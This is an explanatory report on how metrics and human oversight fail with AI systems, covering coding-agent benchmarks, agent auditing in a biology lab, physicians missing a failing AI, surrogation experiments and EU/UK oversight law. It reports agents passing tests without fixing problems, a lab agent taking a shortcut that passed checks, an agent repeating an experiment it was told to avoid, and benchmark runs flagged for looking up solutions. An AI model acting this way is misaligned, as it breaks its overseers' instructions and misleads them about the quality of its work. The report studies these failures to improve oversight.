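| Every step passed its checks | The first step confused two similar clients, and later steps built on the mistake | Odd spikes in later decisions |

In most of these cases, the problem showed up in a different system, often one watched by a different team. The engineers who build a recommendation model watch its accuracy, while a product team watches how long people stay and whether they come back. Pandey notes that such teams check different dashboards at different intervals and may have no agreed way to raise concerns with each other. The repetitive recommendations went on for one to two weeks before anyone confirmed the problem, and the drift towards sensational items went on for several weeks.

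Pandey, the sole author, gives no figures from these systems, so outsiders can't check the cases. The cases are still believable because the Bing bug and Facebook's filters had much the same effect. The evidence for Pandey's proposed monitoring tools is weaker because it comes from artificial data made to resemble the failures the tools were designed to catch.

Even there, one tool was misleading. It measures how evenly a system spreads its recommendations over different categories, with 1 as the most even. Its score rose from 0.965 in the first simulated week to 0.973 in the fourth, although the number of categories had fallen from 20 to 8. The score appears to be scaled to the categories still in use, so an even spread over 8 scores as high as an even spread over 20. A plain count of categories did show the collapse. People who add a second metric to check the first need to test it on a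 case where they already know the answer.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Programming has become the main test of such agents, and their usual score is the share of tasks on which their code passes automated tests. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, judge code by more than whether it passes those tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects.

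Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI, of which 265 had passed the tests, and 47 changes written by people. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The projects had already accepted all 47 of the human changes, but the reviewers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

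After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on the maintainers' judgement than on the tests. Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem at all, so the tests had missed failures they were meant to catch.

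Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in these collections often come from one particular fix and may reject another that works just as well. METR checked a small sample of failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found one valid fix that the tests rejected.

METR's study shows that a score of 60% on such tests did not mean that 60% of the work was ready to use, but it doesn't show what agents are unable to do. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and METR says better instructions might solve many of the quality problems.

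One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A change scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would insist on. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether the agent altered files it had no reason to touch. The agent's own tests must also fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there does not detect the fault. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

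The task writers also tried to cheat by submitting lazy or wrong solutions to see whether they would pass. They submitted unusual but correct solutions as well, to see whether those would fail. This is a more thorough form of the harmful-change check that Kohavi and colleagues recommend.

In June 2026 the highest-scoring model on this test, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. In one task it had to send every warning message through a single new function, but it sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaved correctly, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line of that warning.

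Even this score had to be fixed once people used it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *FrontierCode 1.1* that the revised version gives zero to runs flagged for looking up solutions on the internet. Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

### From code written to software used

A change that a maintainer accepts may still make no difference to anyone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

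| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that counted lines of code would report a 17-fold gain, and one that counted commits would report a 180% rise. But releases, the versions of a program that developers make available to users, rose by 30%.

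Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate how easily AI output can replace this work, using a figure called the elasticity of substitution. Below 1, extra code alone can raise final output only up to a ceiling, and their estimate is 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

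If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and adding more code beyond that gains almost nothing unless people's part of the work speeds up too.

Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and measured use by downloads or by the number of ratings. The number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

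Downloads are closer to the mission than commits, but they don't cover the software that companies write for themselves, and the marketplace comparison doesn't count improvements to existing apps. Demirer and colleagues also cannot tell whether the new apps are poor or people need more time to find them.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from one software company, covering 802 developers and more than 196,000 code changes. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI, as measured by the number of code changes per engineer that the company merged into its software each month.

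The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the target was announced, rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and kept growing as they used it more. Developers could have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, but the changes became larger, and more of them were new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. After strictly controlling for the calendar month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so other companies may gain less.

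The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did the share that needed fixing soon afterwards. This is good evidence that the additional code did not break things more often in ways that people noticed, but engineers reverse a change only after somebody has spotted a fault. It is not evidence that customers wanted the new features or that the code will be easy to maintain. If the share of reversed changes is constant while output doubles, the number of reversed changes also doubles.

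Meanwhile, each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company's metric didn't measure any of this. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or there may be faults that nobody has found yet. The reversal rate stayed flat, but we would expect that at first in either case.

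Other projects show a similar shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports how often changes to AI projects on GitHub from 224 organisations had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes with no trace of AI and was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with one. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. But among "fleet operators", a group with stronger signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

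### How scientists oversee agents

Reading every change more carefully would use up the time that agents are supposed to save, so supervisors have to choose what to check. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describe how this is done at a computational biology laboratory whose scientists test whether coding agents can carry out ordinary research tasks properly. They distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering the agent before it starts.

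In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average those results. The agent's final figures fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed. When the scientists audited the steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. For example, if four flies had speeds of 6, 9, 10 and 15, the average would be 10 and using the third fly would give the right answer. If the last fly's speed were 23 instead, the average would be 12 and the same shortcut would give the wrong answer.

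This kind of auditing takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Asking an agent to explain itself can't replace reading the log, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Live monitoring has to be quicker. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher relied on a simple chart with one line for the left front leg and one for the right. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so the lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong early on. The chart would not catch every error. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the chart still looks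 plausible. The scientists were checking finished runs, so the case shows what a good live signal might look like, but not whether people would act on it in time.

Steering means setting limits and giving instructions in advance. An organisation can restrict which files an agent may open, cap its spending, or require approval before it deletes anything. Instructions are harder to get right. The scientists found that a short prompt left the agent to guess at the method, while a detailed one did part of the work for it and cost more to run. The supervisor worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Agents may also not follow instructions. Amazon's team found that their agent repeated an experiment they had told it to avoid. A hard limit, like the one they put on the number of levels, doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

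### A person in the loop, better metrics or AI reviewers

Passi and Singh argue that having a person in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard. To step in usefully, that person must know what the agent tends to get wrong, see what it is doing, and have enough control to change it. Companies mostly supply the control, through pause buttons and requests for approval, because these are easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work. The person then takes the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. More reliable agents can make this worse, since people who rarely see failures stop looking for them.

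They propose sharing the work between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Companies should let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. Organisations should decide in advance who may stop a run, demand a repeat or inspect the records, and give those people time to do it. Organisations should also count a wrong method as an incident, even when the answer is right.

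The evidence for this comes mainly from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh did not compare organisations that follow the advice with others that don't. There is broader evidence for the problem than for the proposed solution. Reviewers at He's company could still formally reject changes, but they had twice as many to read, and Zillow's analysts kept reviewing homes after their prices were no longer final.

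A good reply to their argument is that many of these failures call for a better test rather than a more watchful person. Running the fly task on several groups of flies would probably have exposed the shortcut. An artificial recording with known answers would have exposed the shifted labels. FrontierCode turns some of the maintainers' objections into checks that run without the maintainers.

AI agents can also do some of the reviewing. On Amazon's costlier system, a second agent checked each program before it ran. The first time the team used it, it corrected 14 faults, including one that would have run an eight-processor job on a single processor for more than ten hours. When progress stalled, a third agent suggested giving the model more information about which books people buy together. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments.

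Both of these agents helped raise the number they were given, and neither questioned it. In one case, though, an agent proposed an improvement that nobody had asked for and that did not count toward its score. The engineers' version had covered only about 17% of the books, because the rest had no record of being bought together with another book. During an unrelated experiment, the agent suggested placing the missing books by their text alone, which extended the system to the whole set. Chandran and colleagues note that this was possible only because the agent had statistics on the data, including how many books were missing.

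An agent with the right data can sometimes find what a metric leaves out, but deciding how much the omission matters is a separate task. Covering more books tends to lower the score on the ones already covered, so someone at Amazon had to accept a lower score in exchange for wider coverage. Chandran and colleagues advise other teams to treat metric fixation as unsolved and to set aside time for people to inspect the results between runs. For the book clusters, that meant looking at the output of 15 runs instead of more than 150 experiments.

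## Experiments on how well people monitor

Amazon's team relied on people to notice that its agent was making clusters of books too small to be useful. Experiments test how well people notice such problems. In some, managers come to treat a number as if it were the goal it stands for, and in others, doctors keep accepting answers from an AI that has stopped working. Many of these experiments are small and use invented tasks, but the researchers decide who works under which conditions, so they can separate causes that occurred together at Zillow and naviHealth.

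### When a measure replaces the strategy

Suppose a company measures customer satisfaction with a survey. A manager who games the survey might send it only to happy customers, knowing that the score then means little. A manager who surrogates mistakes the score for satisfaction itself and stops checking whether it still reflects how customers feel. The company sees the same rising score in both cases.

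*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as the goal it stands for. Participants whose pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal were more likely to do this than those whose pay depended on several. The researchers had predicted this result from attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people faced with a hard question, such as "Are our customers satisfied?", often answer an easier one, such as "Did the score go up?", without noticing. Having several measures that sometimes conflict probably makes this substitution harder.

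Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 people online to imagine running a city's water-treatment plant that needed to cut costs. They chose among nine treatments. All met the safety standard, but those that saved more money left more microorganisms in the water, and the instructions warned that poorer water could harm very old, very young or sick residents. Half of the participants received a fixed $5 on top of their basic fee, and the other half received a share of the plant's savings. On a scale from one to nine, with higher numbers meaning more attention to savings, the fixed-pay group averaged 4.56 and the savings group 6.98, a large gap of about one standard deviation. It made little difference whether the instructions described the city council as rigid about savings or open to warnings.

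But the savings group earned more by choosing cheaper water, so some participants may have known the water was worse and chosen it for the money. That would be self-interest rather than surrogation. An employer needs to know which is happening, because reminding people of the mission can help those who have lost sight of it but not those who are paid to ignore it.

UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* uses the American bank Wells Fargo as an example of surrogation. The bank tracked the number of accounts per customer and ended up with 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. The people who opened them presumably knew that the customers had not asked for them, so surrogation better describes any manager who saw the count rise and concluded that the bank was serving its customers well.

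Black, Meservy and colleagues (2022) removed pay from their experiment in *Surrogation fundamentals*. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Surrogation*, the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, or treat the measure as if it were the goal. This is better evidence that surrogation is a mistake and not just greed, since nobody gained by following the measure.

It also found support for the idea that thinking about the measure takes less mental effort than keeping the strategy in mind. In a separate experiment, Black, Kirwan and colleagues recorded brain activity while people thought about measures and about strategic objectives. The difference in activity resembled the difference between reading concrete and abstract words. People who showed more brain activity and took longer to respond surrogated less. This correlation doesn't prove that telling managers to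 think harder would help.

### A say in the strategy

Some evidence suggests that thinking harder isn't enough. In their 2013 experiment, Choi and colleagues compared different ways of involving managers in strategy. Participants who chose the strategy surrogated less, but to the researchers' surprise, those who deliberated about it without choosing it did not surrogate less. The researchers concluded that taking part in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Sufficient" fits their result, but "necessary" can apply only to the kinds of involvement they compared, because their own earlier experiments had reduced surrogation by changing how people were paid.

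Most employees will never choose their company's strategy, but they could have a say in how it measures their part. Kelly Wang, Linda Chang and Mandy Cheng tested the effect of giving managers that say, in an experiment that UNSW BusinessThink summarises. Managers who were free to change their performance measures were less likely to treat a measure as if it were the strategy (surrogation), particularly in businesses whose environment was changing fast. In the researchers' example, a car company measures innovation by counting new features, and a manager who notices that buyers now care more about after-sales service adds a measure for that. Inviting managers to ask whether a measure still fits reminds them that it isn't the strategy. The same freedom lets them pick flattering measures, so a company that tries this would want someone else to approve the changes.

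### Doctors and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) is a randomised study of how well people catch an AI's mistakes. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help.

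The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it got nine of the first ten recordings right, six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

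The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block of ten to about 58% in the last. Afterwards only six of the 48 volunteered that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

Every recording had only two possible answers, and in the last block the AI always gave the wrong one. Every mistake a physician made there therefore matched the AI's answer, so physicians went along with wrong advice about 42% of the time. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites an older study with similar results, in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

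### Why so few noticed

Nobody told the physicians which answers were right, so they could judge the AI only by how often it disagreed with them. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80% of recordings right, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the AI's.

| Block | AI's correct answers out of 10 | Expected agreement with the invented doctor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 7.4 |
| Second | 6 | 5.6 |
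| Third | 5 | 5.0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 2.0 |

The AI makes one mistake in the first block and four in the second, but the doctor sees only about two more disagreements. A count out of ten often shifts by that much through chance. Over 1,000 recordings, the same change would cut the number of agreements from about 740 to about 560, a drop too large to be explained by chance. A hospital that pooled its doctors' disagreements could therefore detect a failure that no single doctor could be sure of.

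A doctor who notices more disagreement with the AI still has to decide who is wrong. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the experiment, but the physicians' confidence in them did, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

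The study has limits. The AI's performance fell faster and further than most real systems' would. Every physician got the blocks in the same order, so the order may have affected the results. The last block combined two faults, so it's unclear which mattered more. In a clinic, doctors could use the patient's pulse, history and other symptoms, which might help them catch an error, but they would also be busier and more tired.

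### When review lowers accuracy

In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who used it were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. They must have rejected about 10% of the AI's correct answers if they never caught its single mistake, and about 21% if they always caught it.

Whether review helps depends on how often the AI is right (p), how often the reviewer rejects a correct answer (r) and how often the reviewer corrects a wrong one (c):

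accuracy after review = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × c

As an illustration, take r as 10%, the lowest figure for the first block, and c as 58%, the rate in the last.

| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 0% | 58% |

At these rates, review helps only if the AI is right less than about 85% of the time. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and a real reviewer's rates would change with the AI's accuracy. Still, it shows why review can make results worse when the AI is working normally but better when it fails. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, reports the argument that a human reviewer mostly adds noise when the AI is consistently better at the task. It also says that clinicians often dismiss correct advice and accept wrong advice that fits their first impression.

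*Augmentation or erosion?*, another review from the same year, points out that people seldom examine the assumption that a model's accuracy passes to the clinician who uses it. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. In the first block the physicians did worse than the AI, and in the other three they beat it but did worse than they would have done unaided. A hospital would have to choose a standard before it could say whether oversight was working.

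### Forming a view first

One form of cognitive forcing is asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is meant to help them use the AI's advice to update their own judgement rather than replace it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found in experiments that such methods can reduce overreliance on AI.

The method did not help in the heart-sound study. In the last block, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw it from the start. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 14 points either way, so the result is better evidence that the method didn't help than that it did harm. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on how clinicians and language models make the same errors, also cites a trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic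 errors.

One possible reason is that the physicians had no separate information to help them settle a disagreement with the AI. They could replay the recording, but the AI had judged the same recording. Colorado's child-protection teams, who also saw the score second, could compare it with the allegation. Having separate information may matter more than whether people see the automated result first or second.

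*Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes a related argument, that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. In an invented example, a clinician misses 20 of 100 sick patients and an AI misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will miss about two of the same patients. If the AI's ten are all among the clinician's 20, the clinician catches none of the patients the AI missed. A hospital can't tell which case it is in from the clinician's and the AI's separate accuracy figures, but it can find out by comparing which patients each one missed.

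Even if an independent first answer doesn't improve the decision, it leaves a record of how often people and the AI disagree, which a hospital needs for the pooled check. It may also help doctors keep their skills, though it takes more time.

### Advice on hiring and lending

People do not always favour the machine. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who did timed sums and played a game in which they received borrowed money and decided how much to give back. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicant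 had done well.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. People were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

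The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. Reviewers can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias. An employer who saw reviewers disagree with the AI almost half the time might take this as proof of independent judgement.

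In another hiring experiment, reported in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices followed the bias in the advice.

After the Commission's experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, says that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". The evidence for this is what 13 volunteers said about themselves, since the experiment did not vary pressure from an employer. The finding is consistent with the accounts of former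 staff at naviHealth and Zillow. The volunteers also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why better automation can make the remaining human work harder, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People can't keep their attention for long on something where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires more skill than usual because the situation is unusual, but the machine now does the routine work that used to give operators practice. The first people to supervise a new system can rely on their experience of doing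 the job by hand, which their successors lack. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Allegheny County may face this problem as its experienced screeners leave. The heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues can't test the argument about skill, because participants wouldn't lose the skill of listening to hearts over 40 recordings. Schlicker and colleagues do cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which suggests they may lose skill after working with AI. As for attention, the AI in the heart-sound study was wrong on 20 of the 40 recordings and few people noticed, and a system that fails once in a thousand cases would give them far fewer errors to notice.

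Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI safety in healthcare, similarly worried that AI would create jobs that demand constant vigilance, such as checking every area it highlights on a chest X-ray. Some preferred to have the person read the scan and the AI check for mistakes. This keeps doctors in practice and leaves the tedious monitoring to the machine.

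### Remedies and their evidence

Experiments have tested several of the remedies that people propose for these problems.

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tie pay to several measures instead of one | Choi and colleagues, 2012 | Less surrogation |
| Pay a fixed sum instead of a share of savings | Akinyele | Choices 2.4 steps less focused on savings, on a nine-step scale |
| Let managers choose the strategy | Choi and colleagues, 2013 | Less surrogation; discussion alone did not reduce it |
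| Let managers change their measures | Wang, Chang and Cheng | Less surrogation, particularly in fast-changing businesses |
| Answer before seeing the AI's answer | Schlicker and colleagues | No overall gain; 12.5 points lower when the AI was always wrong |
| Remove gender and nationality from the AI | Gaudeul and colleagues | Less gender bias, no less nationality bias |

The surrogation results are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size in a real company, where a measure may shape someone's work for years.

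Seeding errors means slipping known mistakes into the work that people review and counting how many they catch. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends it to any executive who relies on human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 expert seminar, includes how well people detect and override wrong outputs among the things to measure. The heart-sound experiment used this method, so it works as a measurement. None of the experiments above shows whether reviewers become more alert when they know some errors are planted.

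Measuring reviewers' catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%, and narrowing that range to about seven points either side takes 200 planted errors. The organisation also has to remove each planted error before it affects anyone. The Allegheny researchers avoided this problem by studying an accidental fault.

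Rotation moves people between watching the system and doing the work by hand. It follows naturally from Bainbridge's argument, but the experiments above did not test it, and it uses up some of the time that automation saves.

Independent evidence would have helped the heart-sound physicians most. The seminar report says that effective overseers need power over the system, access to the relevant facts and the right intentions. The physicians could overrule the AI and had no reason to want it to be wrong, but they could not find out whether it was wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to track changes in how common a condition appears to be and in which groups of patients the system is used for.

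A tool that tracked only the AI's own output would have missed this failure. Half of the recordings in every block were abnormal, and one can work out from the errors the researchers planted that the AI called six of the ten recordings in the first block abnormal, then seven, six and five in the later blocks. Its output therefore matched the true share exactly in the last block, where every answer was wrong. Confirmed diagnoses for a random sample would have exposed the problem at once, because the AI's accuracy would have fallen from about 45 in 50 to about 30 in 50 in the second block and to zero in the last. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for experts to audit medical AI this way after it reaches the market, using random samples taken over time.

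## Laws that require human oversight

Laws on human oversight mostly protect the power to overrule a system, which the physicians in the heart-sound study already had. Some also require organisations to monitor a process's overall performance. The rules that come closest to requiring a check that the metric serves the mission either cover only government agencies or do not apply yet.

### Decisions about people in EU and UK law

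The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of credit might. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which usually include review of the decision by a person.

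An organisation can avoid these limits by involving a person in each decision, so regulators have had to define how much that person must do. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* summarises guidance from European and British regulators, which says the reviewer must actively check the recommendation, consider all the available data and challenge the system if necessary. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision.

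The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

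The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets that phrase in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For every decision, the reviewer must understand the system's limits, take the relevant data into account and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks don't count, nor does helping to design the system.

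Many employers fall short of this, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on recruitment. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that their software only supported decisions, because a manager chose who went through. In one case study, the software marked applicants red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

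The rule protects individuals, but it gives organisations little reason to examine the score itself. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year. Reviewing each rejection for five minutes would take about 833 hours. Examining a random 200 for 15 minutes each would take 50 hours and tell the employer much more about whether the score picks suitable people. Under the ICO's draft, however, examining the sample would not make the other 9,800 decisions any less automated. An employer that wants to know whether its metric works has to check a sample in addition to reviewing individual rejections, and Article 22 doesn't require that check.

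The ICO has suggested a check across many decisions, but it tests the reviewer rather than the system. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a careful reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They should agree on about 860 cases in 1,000. A reviewer who agreed on 995 would need to explain why, though the reason might be that the cases were easy. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, but naviHealth's case managers say they could not be confident of that.

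The EU may still change Article 22. The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025, as part of a package that simplifies digital laws. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the Commission's new structure. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until its members agree theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

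### The EU AI Act, item by item

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The table follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, on the design of oversight, and *Article 26*, on the deployer's duties.

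| Provision | Duty | Review it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) to (3) | Design the system so that people can oversee it in use, in proportion to its risks | Either |
| 14(4)(a) | Let overseers understand its limits and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance | Either |
| 14(4)(b) | Let them stay aware of automation bias | Case-level |
| 14(4)(c) | Let them interpret the output correctly | Case-level |
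| 14(4)(d) | Let them disregard, override or reverse the output | Case-level |
| 14(4)(e) | Let them stop the system safely | System-level, in an emergency |
| 14(5) | Have two competent people confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and borders | Case-level |
| 26(1) | Use the system as its instructions say | Neither |
| 26(2) and (3) | Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support; deployers may organise this as they like | Either |
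| 26(4) | Use relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls it | System-level |
| 26(5) | Monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and suspend use if it appears dangerous | System-level |
| 26(6) | Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Either |
| 26(7) and (11) | Tell workers, and people whom the decisions concern | Neither |
| 26(8) to (10) and (12) | Register public-sector systems, assess data protection, get authorisation for certain police searches, cooperate with authorities | Neither |

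The monitoring duties in Articles 14(4)(a) and 26(5) are the closest thing to a check on the metric. A deployer that took them seriously would probably notice a system that had broken down or drifted. It might not notice one that worked as designed towards the wrong target, because it monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. Oversight under Article 14 also aims to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would not cover a metric that only wasted the deployer's money.

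A less prominent clause in Article 10 is more relevant to the choice of metric because it requires the provider to consider what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The developer of the hospital's risk score would have had to state its assumption that cost is a measure of illness. Stating the assumption wouldn't have tested it, but a buyer or regulator could then have questioned it. Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and a comparison of equally ill Black and white patients would have found one.

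The six-month minimum for logs is short, because an agency could delete its records before it was able to compare its decisions with their outcomes. The Allegheny score predicted outcomes over the next two years, and the damage from Facebook's weaker quality filters took up to two years to show.

Since July 2026, Article 4a has helped with such comparisons by letting organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not suffice, they give no other party access, and they delete the data afterwards. A hospital could use this provision to repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' test, but the ban on outside access would make it hard to involve independent researchers under it. The article explicitly creates no obligation to run this check, which remains optional for deployers.

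### What applies on 6 December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that would assess and supervise the systems were behind schedule. The new dates are fixed, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the legal text that sets them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

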